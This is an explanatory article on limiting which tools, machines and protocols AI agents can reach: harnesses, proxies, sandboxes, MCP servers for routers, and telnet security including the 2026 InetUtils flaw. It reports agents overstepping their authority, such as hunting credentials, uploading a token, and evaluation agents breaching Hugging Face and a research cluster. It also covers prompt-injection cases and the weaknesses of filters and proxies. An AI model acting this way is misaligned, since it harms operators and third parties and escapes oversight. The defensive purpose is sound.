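# Restricting which network protocols and tools an AI model may use

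## How a language model's request becomes a network connection

A large language model takes in text and produces text, and cannot by itself open a web page, install software or log in to another computer. Developers give it those abilities by connecting it to ordinary software that reads the model's output, carries out the operations requested there and adds the results to the model's next input. Every network connection made on the model's behalf therefore starts in that software, and people who want to limit the model's access apply most of their restrictions there. They can limit which tools the model may use, which machines it can reach, or which protocols (agreed rules by which two programs exchange data) its connections can use.

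Here, a tool is a named function with a description and a fixed input format. The model requests one by producing a tool call, a short structured text that contains the function's name and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software around the model, called the harness, runs the function and returns the result. The model then produces another tool call or a final answer, and the cycle repeats until the model makes no more calls. A model running in such a loop is an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, describing agents as models that act for users by repeatedly calling tools.

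The model receives a tool's description and results but never its code, so it may have no information about which machines the tool contacts. Many tools run on the user's own computer or a company's servers, but model providers run others, typically web search and page fetching, on their own servers. A firewall in the user's office has no effect on a connection that starts in the provider's data centre.

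### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user wants a small website written in Python, and the agent needs Flask, a free library for building websites. Flask is hosted on a public server, the Python Package Index, and the usual program for downloading it is pip.

1. The model emits a tool call for a command shell, the program that runs typed commands, with the argument `pip install flask`. So far this is a line of text, and nothing has happened on the network.
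2. The harness compares the call with its permission rules. It can run the call, refuse it or ask the user. A refusal goes back to the model as the result of the call.
3. If the call passes, the harness starts a process, meaning a running copy of a program, and that process can start others. Each of them has to go through the operating system for files and connections, by means of requests known as system calls. *ClawLess* (2026), a proposed security system for agents, enforces its rules at this interface because file access, network communication and process management all depend on it.
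4. pip has the name of the server, but connections go to numeric addresses. It gets the address from a lookup service, using a protocol called DNS. The lookup already sends data out of the machine. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in a coding agent through which secrets left a developer's computer inside name lookups. The harness demanded approval for many network commands and had mistakenly exempted one.
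5. pip opens a connection to that address using TCP, a protocol that delivers a stream of bytes in order and attaches no meaning to them. The connection also needs a port, a number that tells the receiving machine which of its services the connection is for. IANA's *Service Name and Transport Protocol Port Number Registry* assigns port 80 to ordinary web traffic and 443 to encrypted web traffic.
6. The two programs set up TLS, the encryption used by HTTPS. The server presents a certificate and pip checks it. PyPA's *HTTPS Certificates*, from the group that maintains pip, gives the reason: the check stops someone in the middle from tampering with the download. From here on, an observer along the route has the addresses and the port but cannot read the contents.
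7. Inside the encrypted connection pip sends an HTTP request. HTTP is the protocol of the web, and Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, define it as stateless, which means that a server can interpret each request without remembering earlier ones. As PyPA explains elsewhere, pip requests the list of files available under the package's name, selects one and downloads it, and sometimes goes back for another.
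8. pip prints a few lines about the installation. The harness captures them and adds them to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output.

Installing Flask causes a good deal of traffic that isn't visible in the command `pip install flask`. Flask depends on other libraries, and much of the sequence repeats for each of them. The files may also be on a different server from the list. Some packages run their own code during installation, which can open further connections. A person who approves the command therefore approves connections and code they haven't seen.

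Many organisations make traffic pass through a proxy, a program that can refuse, log or alter it. pip then connects to the proxy and asks it to connect to the index. For HTTPS, pip normally makes this request with a method named CONNECT, whose classic form gives only the target's hostname and port, according to an IETF draft on proxying. The proxy then passes encrypted bytes back and forth without being able to read them. To read them, it has to end the TLS connection itself and open a second one to the server, which works only if an administrator has set pip's machine to trust the proxy's own certificate.

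### How many protocols each kind of tool can use

A fetch tool takes a web address and returns the page. It uses one application protocol, HTTP, usually inside TLS. A search tool is narrower because it sends its queries to one search service, which the model does not choose.

A browser also works mainly over HTTP, with a few related protocols for live data, audio and video. Its makers decide which protocols it supports. Those few protocols still allow a wide range of actions, since the browser may already be logged in to the user's mail or bank. A rule about clicks and keystrokes would be nearly useless, because the same click can do different things on different pages. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss a browser sandbox that applies its rules to HTTP messages instead, because each message identifies the site and the operation, whatever the agent clicked.

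A command shell has no fixed set of protocols. It can use any protocol for which the machine has a program, and one program can support many. *Protocols*, from the documentation of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, lists 26, including several for mail and file transfer and also TELNET, an old protocol for typing commands on another machine without encryption. These are application protocols, which run on top of lower ones such as TCP and TLS, so an agent with a shell and a programming language can write a program that opens a TCP connection and sends whatever bytes a given protocol requires. The agent can therefore still use TELNET after the telnet program is deleted from the machine. A shell can also hold a remote session, keeping a connection open while it sends commands to another machine and receives replies.

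The fourth kind of tool comes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a separate program, called an MCP server, offer tools to a model. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the model. It enforces consent and permissions, and creates one client within itself for each server. Servers are either processes on the same machine or remote services. Each client requests its server's list of tools, which gives a name and an input format for each tool, and sends tool calls to that server.

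Counting protocols is harder for an MCP server because it involves two connections. The client and server communicate over MCP, but the server can connect to other systems using whatever protocol its author chose, such as a database protocol or SSH, the encrypted protocol for logging in to other machines. The model receives only the tool names and formats. An MCP server can be more restrictive than a shell if it offers only one function that reads one table, but a tool with a harmless name can also use a very powerful connection.

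The current version of the standard, which the Model Context Protocol project (2026) released on 28 July, makes the first of the two connections easier to police. Each request is now self-contained and carries the tool's name in an HTTP header, so a gateway between client and server can allow or refuse a call without parsing its body. The gateway still gets no information about the traffic behind the server.

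### Why developers restrict access

Models make mistakes, and a network connection can let those mistakes affect other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of an automatic approval system for a coding agent, describes an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. Other people may lose work if the agent can reach that resource, but if it can't, the command fails and the agent has to try something else.

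In a prompt injection, an adversary plants text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. A fetched web page and the user's request reach the model as one stream of text, and developers have found no dependable way to make a model keep them apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate the two. In one of the eleven attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues analyse, a coding agent read a page with planted instructions and used a tool meant for testing to start a web server on its own machine and make it reachable from the internet, which exposed the machine's files. They suggest limiting that tool to a set range of ports, configurable only from outside the agent's environment, though they add that the right range may depend on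 the task.

Agents also exceed their authority when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. A third encountered a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Each was working on its assigned task but went further than the user had authorised.

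A far more serious case began with the same kind of service as the pip example. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs, with some model-level safeguards off, used a shared package service to get much wider network access than its operators intended. The service was meant to supply packages, but it could also send other requests on the agents' behalf. While pursuing their evaluation tasks, the agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

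Anthropic separately lists one more cause, a model pursuing a goal of its own, and wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time. The cause hardly matters for a rule that blocks connections, because the rule works the same way whether the agent misread its instructions, followed someone else's or ignored them.

All of this is a reason to apply least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. The principle is old and undisputed, but it is awkward to apply to agents. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent's task isn't known until a user describes it in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in a software project. Least privilege would give the agent access to only that issue's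 page and its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then it has read text that strangers may have written.

### Where a restriction can sit

The path from tool call to reply offers six places for a rule. They differ mainly in what information is available there.

| Place | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
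| The tools offered | Names, descriptions and input formats | The particular request, which does not exist yet |
| The single call | Tool name, full arguments, often the user's own words | What the program will do once it runs |
| The process | Every system call by the program and its child processes | The purpose of the action |
| The proxy | Hostname and port; the full request if the proxy decrypts TLS | Encrypted contents otherwise; traffic that takes another route |
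| The network | Addresses, ports and volume of traffic | The command behind the traffic, and its contents under TLS |
| The receiving service | The complete request and the account behind it | Whether the user wanted it |

Withholding a tool is the bluntest of these measures and the easiest to reason about. An agent with only a search tool cannot start a telnet session, however an injected instruction is worded. Rules on single calls allow finer control and apply to every kind of tool, but they are checked against a description of an action before it happens, and a command as short as `pip install flask` starts a long series of actions.

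Controls on the process, by contrast, apply to all the code a tool runs. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can reach, and its limits extend to every child process, including code that a package runs during installation. But the operating system can't determine whether the user wanted Flask. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes combining controls on the call with controls on the process. Its checks on the call, which consider the agent's intent and the origin of its inputs, produce an allowlist, a list of the only actions permitted. The system installs that list in the core of the operating system before the tool's process starts, so the process cannot make a system call outside the list, even if the tool's code is malicious. This improves on either kind of control alone, but the list itself may still permit too much. *Agent Security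 is a Systems Problem* treats whether a written policy captures what the user meant as an open research problem.

The proxy controls egress, the traffic leaving the environment where the agent's commands run. Hostnames are convenient to write rules about, and a proxy is one of the few places where an administrator can list approved sites for every program at once. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a typical arrangement, in which the proxy runs outside the sandbox and allows or blocks connections by hostname. Because it does not decrypt traffic, it cannot distinguish a download from an upload to the same approved site. It also depends on other controls to block direct connections, since a process that can open one could bypass it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states more generally that enforcement may be spread over several points, provided that together they check every relevant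 action before it happens and cannot be bypassed.

Firewalls and routers work mostly with addresses and port numbers. IANA warns that traffic on a registered port does not necessarily correspond to the assigned service, so a rule that allows only port 443 still allows any protocol that two cooperating programs choose to use there.

The receiving service is the only one of the six that normally has both the whole decrypted request and the identity of the account that sent it. It can allow a read and refuse a deletion, which a proxy that filters by hostname cannot do. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, and it lets a server offer fewer tools to a caller with narrower rights. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to deny a call. All these checks depend on the service identifying its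 callers. Some services obey any request that reaches them, so requests to those services must be allowed or refused earlier on the path.

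## Giving a model a session on a remote machine

Administrators manage most routers, switches and servers by logging in remotely and typing commands, usually over SSH but over unencrypted telnet on some older equipment. A language model can write suitable commands and interpret the replies, but another program has to open the remote session and log in. An agent with a command shell could run an SSH program itself, and could then try any login it found on any machine it could reach. An MCP server built for the purpose is easier to control, because the model sends its requests to the server and only the server connects to the machines.

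Juniper, a maker of network equipment, publishes an MCP server for routers that run its operating system, Junos. Cisco's *Network MCP Docker Suite* includes one that reaches Cisco devices over SSH. Such servers also suit old equipment that cannot run new software. *Applicability of MCP for the Network Management* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes turning the scripts that engineers already use on such equipment into MCP tools, without changing the equipment itself.

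### From a question to a router's reply

Ganjian (2025), in *Network Automation with AI and Junos MCP Server*, demonstrates Juniper's server in a lab with three routers. He first asks the model for a table of the routers and their software versions. The model has no information yet about which routers exist, so it first calls `get_router_list`. The server reads the list from a file that the administrator wrote beforehand, which contains each router's address, port, username, and password or key.

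The model then calls `execute_junos_command` for each router, giving the router's name and the command `show version | display xml`. The server looks up the name and, if the router is not in the file, returns an error without connecting. It also compares the command with a list of forbidden patterns. If the command matches none of them, the server opens an SSH session with the stored login, sends the command and returns the output as text. The model makes the table from this text. The Network DNA (2026) describes the same sequence for a Cisco router and adds that the server may close the session afterwards or keep it open for the next command.

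Collecting the output can be difficult because a terminal session is a stream of characters intended for a person, often with no marker for the end of a reply. Software commonly waits until the device's prompt reappears or a time limit expires. *Telnet MCP Server*, a published server for routers that still use telnet, allows ten seconds per command unless the caller sets another limit. If a device is slow, the model may get an incomplete reply or an error and then have to work out whether the command took effect.

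Unlike Juniper's, that server also has separate tools to connect, execute a command and disconnect, so a session can continue across several tool calls. This saves logging in each time, but the effect of a command can then depend on the state of the session. Many routers have a separate mode for changing the configuration, and a line of text that does nothing in the ordinary mode can alter the device in configuration mode. A filter that examines each command by itself can miss the difference.

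*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie et al., 2026), a test in which agents configure simulated networks, uses an interface without this ambiguity. It has separate actions for reading configurations, changing them and running diagnostic commands. The action for changes enters and leaves configuration mode automatically, so the model doesn't have to track the mode.

### What the server can restrict

The simplest restriction is to limit which devices the model can reach. Juniper's server connects only to routers on its list, and *Telnet MCP Server* reads a list of permitted addresses from a setting outside the conversation. Juniper's list can grow during use, however, because a tool named `add_device` prompts the user for a new router's details and makes that router available immediately, until the server restarts. A person has to enter the details, but anyone relying on the list in the original file to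 limit the model's access should disable that tool.

A device list limits which machines the server logs in to, but not what those machines can reach. During the ShowNet experiment described below, a user asked a chatbot whether an address was reachable. The chatbot could not test this itself, so it had a router send the test message. The test failed because of a routing problem, but it shows that a session on a router gives the model some use of the router's own network connections.

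The important choice in restricting commands is whether to run those that nobody has listed. Juniper's server blocks commands that match its list of patterns and runs the rest. Its example list covers restarting a router, switching it off and erasing it. *Telnet MCP Server* likewise permits everything by default except commands classed as dangerous, such as those that enter configuration mode, delete files, restart the device or install new firmware. It logs every command, whether or not the command ran. Any such blocklist is fully effective only if its author thought of every harmful command on every kind of device the server can reach.

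*netmiko-mcp-server*, which supports both SSH and telnet, takes the opposite approach. Its tools for changing configurations are off by default, and it denies even commands that only display information until the administrator supplies a file of permitted ones. This is safer but takes more work, because someone has to list the permitted commands for each manufacturer.

A server can also separate tools that read from tools that make changes. Juniper's server has a tool, `load_and_commit_config`, that loads a new configuration onto a router and puts it into effect. Ganjian had the model use it to add an address to a router and then undo the change. He also explains how to switch the tool off in VS Code, the client he used. That setting applies only to VS Code, so another client connecting to the same server would still be offered the tool unless someone switched it off there too. Removing the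 tool from the server disables it for every client.

Some servers compromise between these two positions. Juniper's server checks proposed configurations against a second list of patterns, and the example list blocks changes to the passwords of the root account and other local users. Claude Marketplaces' *junos mcp* describes a different server for the same routers, whose tool for making changes defaults to a dry run. The server also uses Junos's confirmed commit feature, which restores the router's old configuration unless a confirmation arrives within a set time. This helps when a faulty change cuts off the connection that the administrator needs to repair it.

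Yang and colleagues suggest labelling each tool with its type of operation, its level of risk, whether its effects can be undone and whether a person must approve it. Another draft, *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026), recommends that operators validate, review and audit a model's proposals before applying them to a working network.

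Most router software lets an administrator create an account that can view settings but not change them. If the MCP server logs in with such an account, the router rejects changes even when the server's filter has let the command through. This is probably the most dependable way to give read-only access, because the filter has to predict a command's effect from its text, while the router is the machine that would execute it.

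### Keeping the login away from the model

In Juniper's design, the model specifies a router by name, and the server supplies the password or key when it connects. In the documentation's example for *mctelnet*, another telnet server for language models, the caller instead waits for the login prompt and then passes the username and password as arguments to tool calls. A model can do this only if the password is in its context.

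If a password is in the model's context, the provider of a cloud-based model receives it with the rest of the conversation, and the harness may write it to a log. A prompt injection could lead the model to send it to someone else. The model could also use the password with another tool, such as a shell, which would bypass the MCP server's limits on devices and commands.

The file of logins also needs protection. Juniper's server can run on the user's computer, where an agent with a shell under the same user account could normally read the file. An agent in Anthropic's incident log searched configuration files for credentials, so the risk is a practical one. Running the server on another machine, or under a separate account, prevents the agent from reading the file. The server then needs its own login check, because anyone who can call it can use every login it holds.

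Juniper recommends SSH keys over passwords for production networks. With a key, the server proves to the router that it has the secret without sending it. The `add_device` tool accepts only keys, partly because the form in VS Code does not properly hide passwords as the user types them. The user enters the location of a key file already on the server, so the key never passes through the conversation.

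Secrets can still reach the model through a router's replies. In its guide to a separate MCP server for its Mist products, Juniper warns that configuration data may contain preshared keys (passwords shared by several devices) and credentials for login and monitoring systems. It advises organisations to check where the data goes and consider running the model on their own machines. Some MCP servers replace secrets in the output before returning it, but they have to recognise every format a secret can appear in.

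For web services, a proxy outside the agent's environment can do the same job as the MCP server's login file. The agent's program sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. With HTTPS, the proxy must either decrypt the request or receive it unencrypted over a local link and then set up TLS to the service. The proxy should add each key only to requests for the service that issued it, so that the key isn't sent to other sites. With SSH, login is part of setting up the session, so the program that holds the key usually opens the connection instead, as Juniper's server does.

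Hiding the login password from a model does not limit what it can do on the remote machine, because it can still request any command that the filters and the account allow.

### A trial on a working network

Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, report a trial of such a server at ShowNet, a large demonstration network that engineers build every year for a trade fair in Tokyo. The network also provides internet access to exhibitors and visitors, so a mistake could have affected them. From 31 May to 13 June 2025, 105 engineers used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The chatbot could search the network's design documents, read the project's work tickets and run commands over SSH through the MCP server. It ran commands on 69 devices from four manufacturers.

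Configuration changes were disabled to protect the network. The published code, upa's *mcp-netmiko-server*, includes a tool that sends configuration commands and saves the result automatically, but the chatbot had only its other two tools, which list devices and send commands. The list gave each device's name and operating system but not the commands the device accepts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

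The model issued 1,427 commands, and all but 213 of them (85.1%) were free of syntax errors. That is respectable across so many kinds of equipment, all from manufacturers whose manuals are public. But this rate measures only whether a device could parse the command. A command with correct syntax may still fetch the wrong information, and a syntax error may do no harm if the model corrects it on the next attempt.

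The engineers could also mark answers as helpful or faulty, and 68.1% of the marks were positive. But they rated only 389 of 4,007 answers and chose which ones to rate, so the overall share of helpful answers may be quite different. For checks on the state of the network, 77.0% of ratings were positive, compared with 58.7% for troubleshooting. One failed request was for links that used a certain routing protocol and had the wrong packet size. The model tried to find both properties with a single command on each device instead of working in two steps. In another case, it listed tickets that did not exist.

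In his demonstration, also with GPT-4.1, Ganjian asked the model to save the complete configuration of each router and copy the files to a server. The directory listing printed as proof shows files of 128, 128 and 141 bytes, enough for two or three lines of text. Unless the files were altered before publication, they are far too small to hold complete configurations of routers like these. A read-only session prevents damage to the router, but somebody still has to check the results.

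GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the ShowNet percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. Liu and colleagues provide newer evidence from 3,840 runs on simulated networks, in which hidden tests checked how the network behaved after the agent had finished. Agents built on leading models solved many of the tasks, though their reliability varied with the setting. Agents built on weaker models often failed because they departed from the specification, planned badly or gave up after an unexpected reply, rather than because they didn't know the commands.

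### A raw shell compared with a typed request

With filters, the model still writes commands, but fewer of them. The designer can also replace commands with higher-level requests, such as "connect these two sites", and let ordinary software work out the commands for each device. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this change by varying the interface through which the agent acted while keeping the model, the task and the means of observing the network the same.

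The scale begins with a raw shell, A0. At A1 the agent still writes commands as free text, but the interface accepts only configuration commands from an allowlist, protects the management connection and keeps a snapshot that the agent can restore. A1+ adds a blocklist of specific destructive commands. At A3-T the agent fills in a typed service request with fixed fields. Software then applies the request across several devices as a transaction, checking the result and undoing the whole change if something fails. The scale also includes three levels that the paper does not test. One uses standardised structured configuration for single devices. In another, the agent edits a master description, and software keeps the network consistent with it. The highest level combines that description with service requests.

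The table gives the number of successful runs. A dash means that the authors report no result for that combination.

| Level | New service (20 runs) | New service, with network faults (4 runs) | Change to a live service (6 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, raw shell | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A1, limited commands | 7 | 2 | – |
| A1+, limited commands and blocklist | 11 | 1 | – |
| A3-T, typed request | – | 4 | 6 |

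The clearest result comes from the change to a live service, in which the agent had to add two sites, move two and remove one on a customer's network of 25 sites. With the typed interface it succeeded every time, using 3 steps and about 42,000 tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for a model. With the raw shell it set up about 85% of the required connections every time but never finished. It had used about 375,000 tokens, roughly nine times as many, when it reached the 40-step limit, so nobody knows how many a completed run would have needed.

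Bracciale and colleagues tested both interfaces on the same six seeds, numbers that fix the request and the starting state of the network. If the interfaces were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded whenever their outcomes differed. The chance of all six differences favoring the same interface would then be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but with only six runs per interface, the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The 95% intervals for the true success rate run from 0 to 39% for the raw shell and from 61 to 100% for the typed interface.

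The evidence for the intermediate levels is much weaker. On the simpler task, success rose from 4 to 7 to 11 runs out of 20, but even the difference between 4 and 11 could be chance (p = 0.092). The paper regards the step from A1 to A1+ as noise, since a blocklist forbids commands without helping the agent find the right ones. It also reports no A1 runs on the live change, so the experiment cannot show whether a well-filtered command line would have done nearly as well there as the typed request.

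The pilot also does not show which feature of the typed interface mattered, as the paper acknowledges. The typed request came with transactions, automatic checks and a recipe for the operation that engineers had already written and tested. In the runs with faults, its commands also travelled over a channel that the faults did not affect, while the agents at lower levels had to read a broken network to choose each next command. In practice a buyer would get these advantages together, but somebody has to build them for every kind of service, and a typed request cannot express a change that its designers did not foresee.

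No run at any level damaged another customer's service. The paper attributes this to network isolation, because each customer had a separate routing table and a mistake in one could not spread to the others. It also reports that agents abandoned a task instead of corrupting neighbouring services. Under these conditions, the blocklist had no such damage to prevent. It might be useful for something customers share, such as a firewall with one set of rules for everyone.

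The absence of damage is only partly reassuring. By a standard rule of thumb, if *n* runs produce no damage, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so 20 clean runs are compatible with damage in 15% of cases. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 clean runs, and the paper's standard for a production network is around 1 in 100,000. Even so, the finding gives operators a reason to examine how the network separates its customers before they spend much effort on lists of forbidden commands.

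### The cost of hiding information

Restricting what a model can read also has drawbacks. Bracciale and colleagues did not measure them, because they gave every level the same view of the network, but they cite a study that comes close to doing so. In Ericsson Research's *OperAID*, models tried to repair the central software of a mobile network. The software ran on Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across a group of machines. Each model proposed repair commands, which the test system then carried out. In half the runs, the model could first use seven read-only tools to inspect the running programs, their logs and their settings, while in the other half it had no tools.

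According to Bracciale and colleagues, the tools raised the success rate from 11% to 61%. The project's page, which summarises 900 runs with five models, gives a larger increase, from 7.1% to 70.7%, and an overall success rate of 36.0%. With equal numbers of runs in both conditions, 36 is the average of 11 and 61, whereas 7.1 and 70.7 average 38.9. The smaller increase therefore fits the overall rate better, though the page does not explain the discrepancy. On either set of figures, read-only tools added at least 50 percentage points.

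This is an extreme comparison, between a useful set of tools and none. In one of its three faults, a program referred to a settings file that did not exist. Without tools, four of the five models never repaired this fault, and they had no way to find out which file was missing. The result is strong evidence against removing all observation, but it does not show whether removing two of the seven tools would matter.

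In *SREGym* (2026), a set of tests in which agents repair faults in cloud systems, agents were free to read as much as they wanted. Between 60 and 72% of their tool calls were read-only Kubernetes commands, and they made about 19 to 28 of these before first attempting a repair. A limit on the total number of calls would mainly restrict this reading. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents in network operations, lists such limits among the safety controls of several systems. Separate limits for reading and changing would let an agent investigate thoroughly while still restricting it to a few changes.

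The form of access also affects what agents read. In *SREGym*, an agent called Stratus had purpose-built tools for querying performance measurements and records of how requests moved through the system, and it used them for 15 to 17% of its calls. Claude Code and Codex, two general coding agents, had to find the same sources and write web requests to them, and only 2 to 3% of their calls queried those sources. The agents differ in other ways, so the tools may not account for the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that a few well-designed reading tools could give an agent more useful information than a shell does, while leaving the administrator fewer commands to worry about.

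## Telnet and other protocols without encryption

Telnet is a protocol for typing commands on another machine over a network. Researchers developed it in 1969 for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. *Telnet Protocol Specification* (Postel and Reynolds, 1983) defines the version that became an internet standard. Standard telnet has no encryption, so passwords cross the network in readable form, and it gives the user no proof of which machine they have reached. It is a legacy protocol, meaning an old one that is still in use but lacks protections people now expect.

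Administrators have replaced telnet with SSH for most purposes. Telnet is still used on some routers, industrial controllers and scientific instruments, and some of these offer no other way to log in over a network. *Salty Seagull* (2025), a study of attacks on ship networks, describes a ship's satellite antenna whose control unit has a telnet command line. An agent can manage telnet-only equipment by using the protocol directly or by calling a tool server that uses it.

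### How a telnet session works

The Telnet client, the program on the user's side, opens a TCP connection to the server program on the other machine, usually on port 23. Data and control codes share this connection. A byte with the value 255 marks the start of a control code, and the bytes after it give its meaning. To send 255 as data, a program sends the byte twice.

The terminals of the time differed in their character sets, line widths and keyboards. Postel and Reynolds therefore defined an imaginary standard terminal with a keyboard and a printer, and each program translates between that terminal and its own equipment. Anything more elaborate is an option, which either side may propose and the other may refuse. For example, a client can send the code DO with the number for echoing to request that the server send typed characters back for display. The server replies WILL or WON'T. A very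 simple device can support telnet by refusing every option, which probably helps explain why the protocol has lasted so long in old and cheap equipment.

Other control codes interrupt a running program, discard the rest of its output or check that the server is still responding. Another, Go Ahead, would be useful to software that runs commands for a model, because under the 1983 rules a server sends it when a program has finished its output and needs input. But Postel and Reynolds designed it for terminals whose keyboards locked, and an option lets the two sides do without it, so software can't count on receiving it.

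The 1983 telnet standard has no login procedure. The server typically starts the operating system's login program, which asks for a username and password, and the user's answers travel back as unencrypted text. Anyone who controls a router or switch on the route can record both, as well as every later command and reply. Later extensions add encryption and stronger logins, and telnet can also run inside TLS, but most telnet programs support none of these.

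### Telnet compared with SSH

Tatu Ylönen, a researcher at Helsinki University of Technology, designed SSH in 1995 after an attacker collected passwords by recording traffic on the university's network. SSH usually runs on port 22 and does the same basic job as telnet.

| Property | Standard telnet | SSH |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | None | Encryption covers the login, commands and replies |
| Proof of the server's identity | None | The server proves that it holds a secret key, and the client compares the matching public key with a stored copy |
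| Protection against alteration | TCP detects accidental errors but not deliberate changes | A code computed with a shared secret exposes any change to a message |
| Login method | Usually a username and password, sent as readable text | A password inside the encryption, or a key whose secret part never crosses the network |

SSH's other protections depend on checking the server's identity. On a first connection, the client has no stored key to compare, so it usually shows the new key to the user, who accepts or rejects it. An attacker who intercepts that connection can substitute a different key. If the user accepts it, the encrypted connection runs to the attacker, who receives the password if the user logs in with one. Logging in with a key doesn't reveal the user's private key, but the attacker can still send false replies.

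During an automated login, there may be nobody to confirm that a router's key is genuine. A tool server that accepts any key it receives loses much of SSH's advantage over telnet. The administrator can prevent this by storing the routers' public keys on the server beforehand and configuring it to refuse any others.

Encryption also makes supervision harder. A monitoring device on the network can read the commands in a telnet session, but with SSH the software at one end has to log them. This matters little for an agent, because the tool server is already well placed to record every command. Neither protocol limits which commands the model may send.

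### The r-commands and FTP

The r-commands are Unix programs that the University of California, Berkeley, developed in the early 1980s. `rlogin` opens a remote session, `rsh` runs commands on another machine and `rcp` copies files. Like telnet, they have no encryption. They are weaker than telnet in one respect, because an administrator or user can list other machines and accounts that may connect without a password. The server then relies on the address and username that the connecting machine presents, which an attacker may be able to forge. An agent with a shell on a listed machine could probably use the same arrangement to run commands elsewhere without a password.

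FTP, an old protocol for transferring files, incorporates a subset of the telnet protocol, according to a passage on remote login in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia. Plain FTP sends the username, password and files unencrypted, so someone along the route can read them or alter a file before it arrives. It has no equivalent of the certificate check that pip makes, so an agent that downloads software this way needs another check, such as verifying a digital signature on the file.

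FTP client programs can also have flaws. Debian, which produces a widely used version of Linux, lists a 2026 flaw in one FTP client as unresolved. The flaw allows command injection when the client retrieves files. SSH has encrypted replacements for both `rcp` and FTP, so an agent rarely needs the originals unless the machine at the other end is too old for SSH.

### The InetUtils flaw of January 2026

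The GNU project, which maintains free versions of many Unix programs, distributes telnet, FTP and several r-commands together in a package called InetUtils. On 20 January 2026, the InetUtils developers published a warning that an attacker could skip the password check in the package's telnet server, telnetd, and log in as root, the account with full control of a machine. The public catalogue of security flaws lists this one as CVE-2026-24061.

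Telnet has an option for sending settings from the client to the server before login. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability affecting GNU Inetutils Telnetd* (2026) explains that telnetd passed one such setting to the login program without checking it properly. The *January 27 Advisory* (2026) from Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed machines, gives the fault's severity as 9.8 out of 10. It dates the fault, which went unreported for more than ten years, to GNU Inetutils version 1.9.3, released in May 2015.

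Attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within hours of publication. According to Censys, GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning and attacks with its own sensors, had counted 183 addresses doing so by 26 January. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities the same day, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *GNU security advisory (AV26-047)* (2026). NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2026-24061 affecting GNU InetUtils* (2026) urged organisations to look for signs of a break-in as well as install the fix, which is sensible because an update does not remove an intruder who is already there.

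The developers had a fix ready in January, but the project's announcement of the finished release, version 2.8, is dated 29 April (forwarded by Coopersmith, 2026, in *inetutils-2.8 released with 2 CVE fixes*). On 6 February, almost three months before that version existed, York University (2026) advised upgrading to it. In the meantime, Linux distributions added the fix to their own copies of older versions. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24061* (2026), last updated on 2 February, lists three Ubuntu releases as fixed and four older ones as needing evaluation. Owners of appliances with a built-in copy generally have to wait for the manufacturer to update it.

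Version 2.8 also made the server ignore all settings from clients except those the administrator has chosen to accept. The reason given in the announcement is that an attacker can misuse many different settings to gain privileges. This allowlist should also stop variants of the attack that nobody has thought of yet.

The same release fixed another flaw with a score of 9.8. Censys' *March 18 Advisory* (2026) describes it as a memory error in the code that negotiates options, which could let an attacker take control of the machine before logging in. Censys knew of no confirmed attacks using it at the time.

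On 2 December 2026, security researcher Liad Levy disclosed a flaw very similar to January's in a different telnet server, Netkit's telnetd, according to *Critical Telnet Flaw Gives Hackers Root Access on Ubuntu and Kali Linux* (Faisal, 2026). This server is available for Debian, Ubuntu, Kali and Gentoo Linux, and the flaw came from a change Debian had made to it. As in January, the server passed settings from the client to the login program, and the flaw scored 9.8. *Fallo crítico de Telnet permite acceso root a Ubuntu y Kali Linux* (2026) also reports that a remote attacker can become root without a password. No patch was available on 3 December.

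In all three cases the faulty code runs before login, so anyone who can reach the port can attempt the attack, and a strong password does not prevent it. Restricting which machines can reach the port reduces the risk from both known and undiscovered flaws. SSH servers also process data from strangers before login, so the same restriction is useful there.

### How many machines are exposed

The most widely repeated figure for the January flaw, nearly 800,000, comes from Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet for insecure machines. TechRadar's *Experts flag around 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks* describes it as the number of addresses with telnet fingerprints, meaning addresses where something responds like telnet, whichever program is running. Shadowserver's *Accessible Telnet Report* likewise covers any telnet service reachable on port 23, and rates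 this exposure as medium severity.

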